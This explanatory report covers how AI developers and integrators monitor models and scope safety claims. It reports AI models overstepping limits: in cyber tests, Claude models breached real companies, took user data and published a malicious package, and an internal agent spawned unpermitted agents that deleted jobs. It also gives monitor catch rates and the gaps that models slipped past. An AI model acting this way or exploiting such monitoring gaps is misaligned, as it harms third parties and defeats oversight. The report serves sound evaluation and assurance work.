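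Reselling a model through a cloud company puts another party between the developer and the customer. Anthropic says its policies for its most capable models apply wherever customers use them, including on other companies' clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can use some models only if they choose a setting that lets AWS keep data and share it with the model's developer. AWS's documentation gives Claude Fable 5 as an example, but a later change by Anthropic may have made that out of date.

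| Route | What the developer can review later |
|---|---|
| Developer's own service, with retention | Stored prompts and answers |
| Developer's own service, zero retention | No stored conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nothing in Anthropic's own storage; the customer controls the data |
| Amazon Bedrock, sharing on | Data that AWS keeps and shares |
| Downloaded weights on the customer's servers | Nothing, unless the customer sends it |

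Retaining transcripts can also help a developer find out what happened while a safeguard was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the conversations of contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their verdicts, so there were no warnings to review. Anthropic still had transcripts, which it would not have had under zero retention, so it could run another classifier over them afterwards. It found no evidence of concerning misuse.

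The case for zero retention is also strong. A hospital or law firm may be unable to let another company store its conversations, and stored data can leak. Such a customer can reasonably choose zero retention, but it then has to look for misuse across its own accounts. Customer-controlled storage might offer a compromise, but Anthropic has published few technical details, so it is hard to judge how much misuse could still be detected across requests.

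### Who can read a model's full reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Anthropic has shown customers summaries of this reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. For Fable 5, it also paraphrases much of the text the model writes between tool calls. Both measures make it harder for competitors to train models on Claude's output, but they also leave a customer's monitor with less information than Anthropic's, which can use the original reasoning. A summary can omit the detail that would have raised an alarm, so a catch rate Anthropic measured on full reasoning may not apply to the customer's monitor.

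AI companies sometimes give outside evaluators special access to their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server can also read everything it writes.

Even a model's full reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In its tests, recent models also got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. An integrator that sees only actions and summaries therefore has good reason to rely more on hard limits.

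### How much of its own agents' work Anthropic monitors

Anthropic monitors its employees' AI agents mainly by having other Claude models read records afterwards. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this system and its limitations. According to the security researcher's commentary, one monitor read all the reasoning from common agent setups. Another checked 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. If responses in that other traffic were sampled independently, a run of 100 had an 18% chance of having at least one checked, and the checked responses might not include the harmful step.

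The monitoring system didn't cover some agents at all. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start other agents without permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

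METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The public version left out some specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. After reading the withheld examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

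Anthropic had already acknowledged some gaps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic said it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. For its own high-risk tests, it had added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs and alert a person. These changes came after the period the risk report covers, so METR's finding may not describe Anthropic's current monitoring. Outsiders can't check how many of the withheld weaknesses Anthropic has fixed.

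## What happened when test environments were not isolated as stated?

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by a company called Irregular, had a live internet connection, and neither company had checked for one.

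The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Developers use them before a release to find out how much a model could help an attacker.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. It checked 141,006 runs, found three incidents across six of them, and disclosed the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

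That review covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search only after that, to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has the order wrong, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents before that search.

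| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
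| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

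### An assumption that neither company checked

Anthropic and Irregular assumed that no machine in the exercise could reach the internet, so the model's actions would affect only simulated systems. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that there was no internet access, but the prompt could not block a connection. Irregular, which built the environment, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the misconfiguration until July.

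The companies' public accounts don't explain exactly what each told the other. But Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, because real attackers have it. A customer therefore can't assume that a simulation is offline. One company might use "simulation" to mean that the targets are fictional, while the other takes it to mean that the network is sealed. Both could then approve the same test with different environments in mind.

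Irregular had also assumed that the fictional company in one test didn't share its name with a real one. It normally checks for this but missed a little-known domain. The mistake would have been harmless on a sealed network, because the model couldn't have reached the real company. Someone could also register a matching domain after the check, so Irregular plans to check again before each run.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of them. According to Irregular, the attacks on real systems also usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Testing for an internet connection beforehand would have been much easier, but the test would have needed to cover every machine. In one incident the model's own environment had a direct connection,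 but in two others the models reached the internet through other machines in the exercise, which a check from only the model's own machine could have missed.

No model had to bypass a barrier in any of these four incidents. According to a correction in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, the environment was already connected, so the models did not "escape."

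### Testing without the usual safeguards

Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. The models kept their safety training, but preventing harm depended mostly on the network boundary. If, for example, the classifiers would have stopped 95% of harmful runs, switching them off made a missing boundary 20 times as likely to lead to harm. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

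Leaving the usual safeguards on would have made the tests impossible. Anthropic later ran the transcripts of the three July incidents through Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. But they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an offensive exercise, so they would have stopped every run at the start. A test like this needs a monitor that can check whether the exercise allows a given target.

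Anthropic also tried two other monitors on the same transcripts. One was the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run, and the other reads transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 66% | Would have blocked 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had described the harm itself |

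The after-the-fact monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Access to a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the monitor repeated the model's mistake.

### From an operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models had been following instructions to attack a target, and Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. By August 31 it was also blaming the models' behaviour. The September assessment described biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified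 carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence for biased reasoning came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real. Both models could recognise the evidence but often didn't during a task.

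Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic replayed parts of its run with altered information. With further evidence that the company was real, the rate at which the model interacted with the company's site barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

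The September assessment also weakened a hopeful observation from July, when Anthropic had cautiously noted that its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its attempts to examine the models' internal states gave weak evidence, so it remains unclear whether any of them knew their targets were real and continued anyway.

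The July diagnosis was still partly right, because faults in the test pressured the models to look elsewhere. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. The internal research model also lost its target. In replays where the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of discovering the loss.

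Irregular doubts that the incident with the matching name reveals much about any particular model. Models from several of its customers targeted the same site, and it says most frontier models would have found the site easy to exploit. That is a good reason not to single out one developer, but a fault that many models share may need more attention than one found in a single model.

Sealing the test environments and verifying that they were sealed would have prevented all four incidents, however badly the models reasoned, and this is the remedy if the setup was the main cause. If the models' behaviour was also a cause, developers must change the models' training too, because some environments are supposed to have internet access. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately connected it.

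Anthropic's newer models behave better, but not well enough to make isolation unnecessary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

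### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules for its partners. It says it follows the same rules. The table combines these rules with the changes Anthropic announced to its own monitoring, testing and training.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Nobody had verified the isolation | No internet access by default, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation |
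| A sandbox may have unknown weaknesses | The model tries to get out under close supervision before the evaluation starts; stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests |
| Prompts set no limits on where to search | Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries |
| Some tasks had become impossible | Partners confirm that each task can be solved |
| Nobody stopped the runs in progress | A monitor that knows the exercise's limits ends a run that breaks them and alerts a person |
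| Models explained away evidence and carried on | More training that rewards stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and release tests that include a misconfigured exercise |

Under the new rules, prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and could lead a model that relies on it to treat real systems as fake.

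Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the exercises that reward stopping, and another without them. It released the second because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake and thinks their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

The Next Web sees the incidents as a problem with the evaluation supply chain, the outside companies that build tests for AI developers. All four happened in one supplier's environments, but Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes in its own recent evaluations. Models had used some of these faults, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Better supervision of suppliers would therefore solve only part of the problem. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions together with its customers.

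### How setup errors distort test results

A faulty environment can also distort measurements of what a model can do. The internal research model lost its target machine because that machine was set to run for only 24 hours, while the runs in these incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of exercises, but the target shuts down too early in 20% of runs. The measured success rate would be 40%, and a developer that relied on it would underestimate how dangerous the model was.

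A setup error in a test that AISI reported in December 2026 gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which could have had the opposite effect. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to find out whether models could discover and exploit a route by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

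Suppose a model with the extra access compromises the network with probability $p$, and without it would first have to gain equivalent access, with probability $q$. Its chance of success without the extra access would then be $q \times p$. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that $p$ is at least about 78%, at 95% confidence, but provide no estimate of $q$. If $q$ were one half, a model that always succeeded in the test would succeed only half the time on the intended network. If the successful runs never used the extra access, the error would make no difference. Checking how those runs began, or repeating them with the intended access, would show how much the error mattered.

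The extra access matters less for comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and if it started with the same access, the newer models' advantage was real. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and included no active defenders, but it chose and disclosed those conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on.

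## How should developers and integrators state where a guarantee holds?

Developers and integrators should name the exact configurations in which a guarantee was tested, list their assumptions about the deployment environment, and make one organisation responsible for each assumption. If Anthropic and Irregular had written down who would make sure the test machines were offline, one of them would probably have noticed the live connection. Other fields have had rules for writing such statements for decades, and AI developers can borrow much from them.

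### A security rating that left out the network

In 1995, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave Windows NT 3.5, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, a security rating called C2. A system with this rating was supposed to stop people from opening files without permission and to record their attempts. According to Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview*, the evaluation covered NT only as a standalone system, and work on its networking was still under way. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported that the evaluation used two Compaq computers with their floppy drives disabled. On an ordinary PC, someone could bypass NT's permissions by starting the computer from a floppy disk, without running NT, and could then read or delete files.

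The Defense Information Systems Agency nevertheless planned to install NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. A review the agency had commissioned warned that the floppy problem left NT unable to provide the required protections. The agency's chief information officer said she wasn't aware of that conclusion and relied on the NSA, which had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". The rating was correct for the machines evaluated, but it didn't show that the agency's machines would be secure.

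The NSA's programme later evaluated NT 4.0 with networking. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* lists the exact conditions: one service pack plus one patch, four Compaq models and six configurations. Microsoft also warned customers that its setup checklist would reproduce the evaluated software configuration but would not make their installation C2-compliant, because compliance also depended on how they ran it.

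### Assumptions that nobody tests

Under Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the C2 ratings, a developer who wants a certificate writes a security target. In it, the developer states which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which settings the customer may use, and what the product needs from its environment. If the security target allows several configurations, each must meet the requirements. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body issues the certificate.

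A developer might assume that the product will not connect to an untrusted network, or that users will not write down their passwords. Under Common Criteria (2022), evaluators may object to an unrealistic assumption, but otherwise they accept the assumptions without testing them. The certificate therefore applies only if the assumptions hold, and the customer has to make sure that they do.

Developers can make assumptions about their product's surroundings, but not about how the product itself behaves. If the product relies on another company's component and the evaluators can't get evidence about that component, it counts as part of the surroundings. The security target must then include a requirement that the component works as intended.

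This rule would be useful for AI products. Suppose a company builds a customer-service agent on another developer's model and has no evidence of how often that model refuses harmful requests on the company's own serving stack. The company should list those refusals as something it depends on, not as a tested feature of its agent. Customers would then know that the company had not tested them.

When a certified product changes, the developer can extend its certificate through a simpler maintenance process or a more thorough re-evaluation, according to *Assurance Continuity* (2025) from CSEC, Sweden's certification body. The Japanese scheme allows maintenance only if the change has little effect on security, according to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance Addendum* adds that new security settings or requirements for the environment may be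 too big a change for maintenance.

The Japanese scheme also offers re-assessment for products that haven't changed, because attackers' methods improve. Claims about refusals have the same problem, since a model running in exactly the tested configuration can become easier to misuse after someone discovers a new type of jailbreak.

### Tested, affirmed and unsupported environments

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the US standards agency NIST and Canada's Centre for Cyber Security review the results. The certificate lists the module's version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. If the laboratory tests on a rented cloud server, it must confirm the operating system version, hardware platform and processor. The laboratory can substitute a virtual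 machine for the operating system only if the certificate will list the virtual machine.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) also has rules for moving a module to an environment that isn't on its certificate. At the lowest security level, a vendor can move its software to a compatible operating system without changing the source code, and affirm that the module still works there. But the vendor must also state that no claim can be made about the module's correct operation or the strength of its keys in that environment. If the move requires changes to the source code, a laboratory has to review and retest the module.

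When a vendor makes a small update, any listed environment that the laboratory doesn't retest comes off the certificate unless the laboratory can justify keeping it. NIST and its Canadian partner can revoke a validation if the list of tested configurations is wrong in a way that affects security.

An AI developer could use the same categories. It might say that it tested a model's refusals on one version of vLLM, expects similar results on SGLang, and makes no claim about other engines. This would be more informative than "supports vLLM, SGLang and Ollama", which might mean only that the model runs on them.

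The middle category deserves less trust for AI models than for encryption, though. An encryption routine has a right answer for every input, so a module can test itself on a known example and stop if the result is wrong. Refusals have no test this simple. Even for encryption, NIST pays close attention to chips. In August 2026, it added "family and microarchitecture" to its guidance on processor features that speed up encryption.

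### A different list for each property

The developers of seL4, the kernel with machine-checked proofs, publish which properties they have proved for each configuration. The table shows four configurations from *Verified Configurations*. Integrity means a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality means it can't learn information without permission.

| Configuration | Code follows its specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
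|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive board | Proved, except for an optimised route still in progress | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit ARM, Jetson TX2 board | Proved | In progress | Not yet |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the optimised route | Not yet | Not yet |

Someone who read only that "seL4 is formally verified" might run it on an ordinary x86 server to keep two customers' data apart, but the confidentiality proof doesn't cover that configuration. seL4's *Supported platforms* includes boards with no proofs at all, which it labels "unverified". The developers also list what the proofs don't cover in any configuration, including the code that starts the kernel.

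Each verified configuration comes with a settings file, so a user can build exactly the kernel that the proofs describe. A change to the code or the configuration may require new proofs, which take longer to write than the software. As a result, far fewer configurations are verified than supported.

AI developers could also list the environments where each property holds separately. For example, a coding agent's sandbox might limit file access on every Linux machine a company owns but block Unix sockets only on those with an optional filter.

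### Conditions that the system checks for itself

Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work. These can include road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Regulatory checks differ between countries and states. California, for example, requires a manufacturer applying to deploy driverless cars to identify the domain and describe how the cars react outside it.

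The vehicle also has to respond if conditions change during a journey. If heavy snow is outside the domain and starts to fall, a highly automated car must bring itself to a safe stop, while a less automated one can ask the driver to take over. Windows NT had no comparable way to detect that someone had connected it to a network its evaluation didn't cover.

Claude Code's failIfUnavailable setting enforces one condition by making the agent exit if its sandbox can't start. Each time a product starts, it could also compare its operating system, engine version and settings with a list of tested configurations, and either stop or warn the user and the administrator if they don't match. This works for conditions that software can read directly, such as a version number, but software can't easily tell whether an employee has enough training to supervise the agent.

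### What AI researchers and developers record

Researchers often don't report the environment in which they tested a model. Pape and colleagues, who measured how much the inference engine changes a model's answers, also surveyed more than 35,000 papers from leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 9,018 papers in which researchers ran open-weight models themselves.

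Of these, 2,257 papers came with no code, and only 36% of them named the engine. Another 6,098 linked directly to a GitHub repository. About 63% of the repositories specified the software environment, for example in a list of required packages. The share rises to 68% without the 460 repositories that were deleted or contained no code. Even these figures overstate how many repositories fully specified the environment, because a list of packages can name vLLM without giving its version.

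The survey covers research papers, so it doesn't measure how well companies document their products. But integrators often choose a model partly because of published results, and in many cases they couldn't reconstruct how the researchers obtained those results.

Pape and colleagues recommend different records depending on how much of the serving stack the tester controls.

| How the model runs | What to report |
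|---|---|
| On the tester's own machines | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the prompt and chat template, relevant optimisations |
| On a managed service | Provider, exact model identifier, date, all API settings, and any revision number or system fingerprint that the service supplies |
| Through a router | Router and version, routing rules, the provider and model that handled each request where available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

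A system fingerprint is a code that changes when the provider changes its servers. Without one, a customer may be unable to tell whether a managed service has changed since they tested it. Pape and colleagues therefore advise repeating important tests and treating each result as valid only for the date of the test.

These lists are meant for benchmark scores. Anyone making a safety claim also needs to report the system prompt, the filters, and what happens when a filter is unavailable.

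Product documentation can be more detailed than a research paper. Anthropic's page on Claude Code's sandbox lists the supported platforms and explains what runs outside the sandbox and what happens if the sandbox can't start. It also records when some behaviour changed. For example, before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if users had turned them off in their own settings. An integrator that tested an older version would need this note to know what its test covered.

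### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this documentation. A company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must keep the records listed in the Act's Annex IV, including the versions of relevant software, the hardware on which the system is meant to run, and signed and dated test reports. The instructions for customers must state the tested levels of accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

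Providers of general-purpose models have less specific duties. Annex XI requires them to tell the authorities, on request, what infrastructure and tools are needed to integrate the model. Annex XII requires them to tell companies building on the model which software versions are relevant. Most open-source models are exempt from both annexes unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But these are the models integrators most often run on engines and chips they choose themselves, where this information would be especially useful.

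A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance and the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment. Moving a system to a different engine could therefore be a substantial modification if it weakened a required safeguard.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a different test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compressing a model to 4 bits uses almost none, so a company could accidentally remove most of a model's refusals, as happened in some of the compression experiments, without taking on a provider's documentation duties.

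The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should check which date now applies to them.

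The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a standard form with spaces for the hardware and software that a model requires. But a model may run on hardware where no one has tested its refusals.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) comes closer to what an integrator needs. It asks organisations to show that a system performs well in conditions similar to those they will use it in, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions it was developed in. It leaves them to decide which conditions matter and how to describe them.

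### Rewriting "commands run in a sandbox"

Suppose a company gives Claude Code to developers on Macs and Ubuntu machines, and its security team has told managers that "commands run in a sandbox". The table expands that statement into a full claim about writing files. The dates, platforms and test results are invented, but the settings and exclusions come from Anthropic's documentation.

| Part of the claim | Full statement | Responsible |
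|---|---|---|
| Property | Shell commands that Claude runs, and the processes they start, cannot write outside the project folder, a temporary folder and the folders on the company's approved list | Developer |
| Approved folders | The security team keeps the list and approves additions | Integrator |
| Platforms | macOS 26 and Ubuntu 24.04; no claim for native Windows | Integrator |
| Versions | Claude Code 2.1.285; the test record gives the versions of bubblewrap, socat and the socket filter | Integrator |
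| Settings | Sandbox and file isolation on; failIfUnavailable on; unsandboxed retries off; no excluded commands; Unix sockets blocked; all set centrally | Integrator |
| Exclusions | Claude's file-editing tools, hooks, local MCP servers, commands that employees type themselves, and damage inside the permitted folders | Developer |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Claude Code exits | Developer |
| If only the socket filter is missing | Claude Code still starts, so the company's device-management software checks for the filter | Integrator |
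| Date | Tested December 1, 2026; retest after any change to the lines above, and at least every 90 days | Integrator |
| Evidence | On each platform, Claude tried to create a file in the home directory with a shell command, and the sandbox blocked it | Integrator |

The organisation responsible for a statement is the one that can make it true or find out if it's false. Anthropic controls how the sandbox works and which tools run outside it, so only Anthropic can keep the list of exclusions up to date, but it can't know whether a customer's Ubuntu machines have the socket filter. The integrator is responsible for most of the lines because they concern its own machines.

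The table lists the two kinds of failure in separate rows because Claude Code handles only the first. If they shared a row, the security team might not realise that it is responsible for checking for the socket filter.

The row for settings includes the words "all set centrally" because the claim depends on where the settings are made as well as on their values. If an administrator turns off unsandboxed retries centrally, Claude Code also ignores any settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox. If each developer turns off these retries in their own user settings, a downloaded project can still exclude some commands from the sandbox, so the claim does not hold.

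The evidence row specifies that Claude ran the command, because commands that an employee types at Claude Code's own shell prompt normally run outside the sandbox and so usually would not test it.

Most employees don't need the whole table. The company could tell them: "On Macs and Ubuntu machines, commands that Claude runs can change files only in your project and a few approved folders. Claude's other tools don't have this limit." The original sentence could lead employees to think that the sandbox works on every computer and that it contains the whole agent, and this short version corrects both mistakes.

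A claim about refusals needs a rate as well. "The model refuses harmful requests" might become: "On December 1, 2026, this 4-bit model file complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests from a named set, with one attempt each, on a stated version of vLLM at temperature 0 with our system prompt." If those requests are a random sample of the kind the company cares about, the true compliance rate is probably between 0.7% and 2.1%. The developer could supply the requests and its own result for comparison, but the integrator has to run the test on its own stack.

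### Do such lists go out of date too quickly?

A dated list of tested versions lets an administrator see whether the installed version of an inference engine or agent has been tested. This software changes so often that the list may be out of date within weeks, but a claim without versions goes out of date just as quickly, and readers can't tell when.

The work needed to keep a list current depends on the kind of protection. If the company in the example installs a new version of Claude Code every week, it has to run its sandbox test 104 times a year, once a week on each of two platforms. A script can do this in minutes. Repeating 1,000 harmful requests for every combination of model, engine and precision takes much more work. An integrator can reduce that work by supporting fewer combinations and keeping the same engine version between tests.

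Tying a claim to an exact version could also discourage people from installing security fixes. NIST deals with this by offering vendors a fast route to fix, test and revalidate a module with a known vulnerability. An integrator can usually install an urgent fix immediately, mark the claim as untested on the new version, and run the tests afterwards.

### Could the lists help attackers?

An attacker can learn from a full claim where a protection is missing. If a company announced that its Windows laptops run Claude Code without a sandbox, an attacker could target the employees who use them. The attacker could learn part of this from Anthropic's public documentation, but not which computers the company owns.

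The company can publish one version of the statement and keep a more detailed one private. The public version should give the guaranteed property, the supported platforms and the exclusions, because customers need them to judge the claim. Exact patch levels, filter thresholds and the names of machines that failed a test can stay with the security team, its auditors and customers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

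NIST does something similar for cryptographic modules that fall under US arms-export rules. The public entry gives the certificate number, dates and security level, but leaves out the product's name, its vendor and the tested environments. The vendor receives the full certificate through the laboratory. Someone who sees only the public entry can't tell whether a particular computer is among the tested environments, so this much secrecy would be a poor choice for an ordinary AI product. The integrator needs to know at least the tested platforms and the exclusions, or it may repeat the mistake the Defense Information Systems Agency made with Windows NT.

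## How can such a claim be tested and audited?

Suppose an AI agent runs on four platforms, with its sandbox on, weakened or off. The model behind it can run on five inference engines, three types of chip and three levels of precision, and people reach it by four routes, such as the developer's app or an API. That makes

$$4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 2{,}160$$

combinations. If a test of refusals takes 430 prompts, a developer would need about 930,000 answers to test them all.

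An integrator that uses only five or six of these combinations should test each of them. The developer can't know which ones its customers will choose, so it needs a good way to pick a sample to test.

### Testing every pair of conditions

In pairwise testing, the tester picks a small set of combinations in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For example, at least one test must combine macOS with 4-bit precision, and at least one must combine vLLM with API access. The example has 200 pairs, and each test covers 15 of them. The developer needs at least 20 tests because there are 20 pairs of engine and platform, and each test can cover only one.

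*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, describes an application that must work with several operating systems, browsers, network protocols, processors and databases. These combine into 72 possible platforms, and 10 tests cover every pair of components.

Combinatorial testing works because most software failures depend on only one or two conditions. In a NASA database system, 67% of the failures each depended on just one value. Tests of every pair of values would have found 93% of the failures, and tests of every group of three would have found 98%. In all the systems NIST studied, no failure depended on more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it adds that they aren't guaranteed to find every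 defect.

Pairwise testing alone is much weaker. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and consider it insufficient for critical software. The compiler bug on Anthropic's TPU servers appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so at least three conditions had to coincide to trigger it. The example above has 80 combinations of platform, engine and access route, and 20 tests can cover at most 20 of them. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 80 tests.

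NIST's figures also come from conventional software, where a fault usually gives a wrong result whenever its conditions are met. A model that refuses slightly less often on one engine will still pass most individual tests, so each of the 20 combinations needs hundreds of prompts. And the method covers only the conditions the tester lists, so the tests may never vary an omitted one, such as the batch size or Ubuntu's security policy.

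Some combinations can't exist, such as a working Claude Code sandbox on native Windows. The tester has to remove any test that includes one and make sure that other tests cover the valid pairs it contained.

Finally, the tester must know the right result, and engineers call the difficulty of knowing it the oracle problem. This is easy for a sandbox, because a forbidden write should fail. For refusals, a person or another model has to judge each answer, and automatic judges make mistakes, as they did in Kadadekar's batching experiment.

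### Harmless probes for hard limits

A probe is a harmless action that a protection should block. Someone runs it in the environment where the agent will work and checks whether the protection blocks it. In Claude Code's documented check, for example, Claude tries to create a file in the home directory. Anthropic tells the user to decline if Claude asks to retry the command outside the sandbox. If the file appears, and the home directory isn't on the list of permitted folders, the user should delete it and check that the sandbox is on and its required packages are installed.

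A blocked write can have other causes. A permission rule may have stopped the command before it started, or the disk may be full. Running a similar command that should succeed helps rule these out. The table lists a few probes for Claude Code.

| Probe, run by Claude as a shell command | Expected result | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file in the home directory | Fails | The command never ran, or the home directory is a permitted folder |
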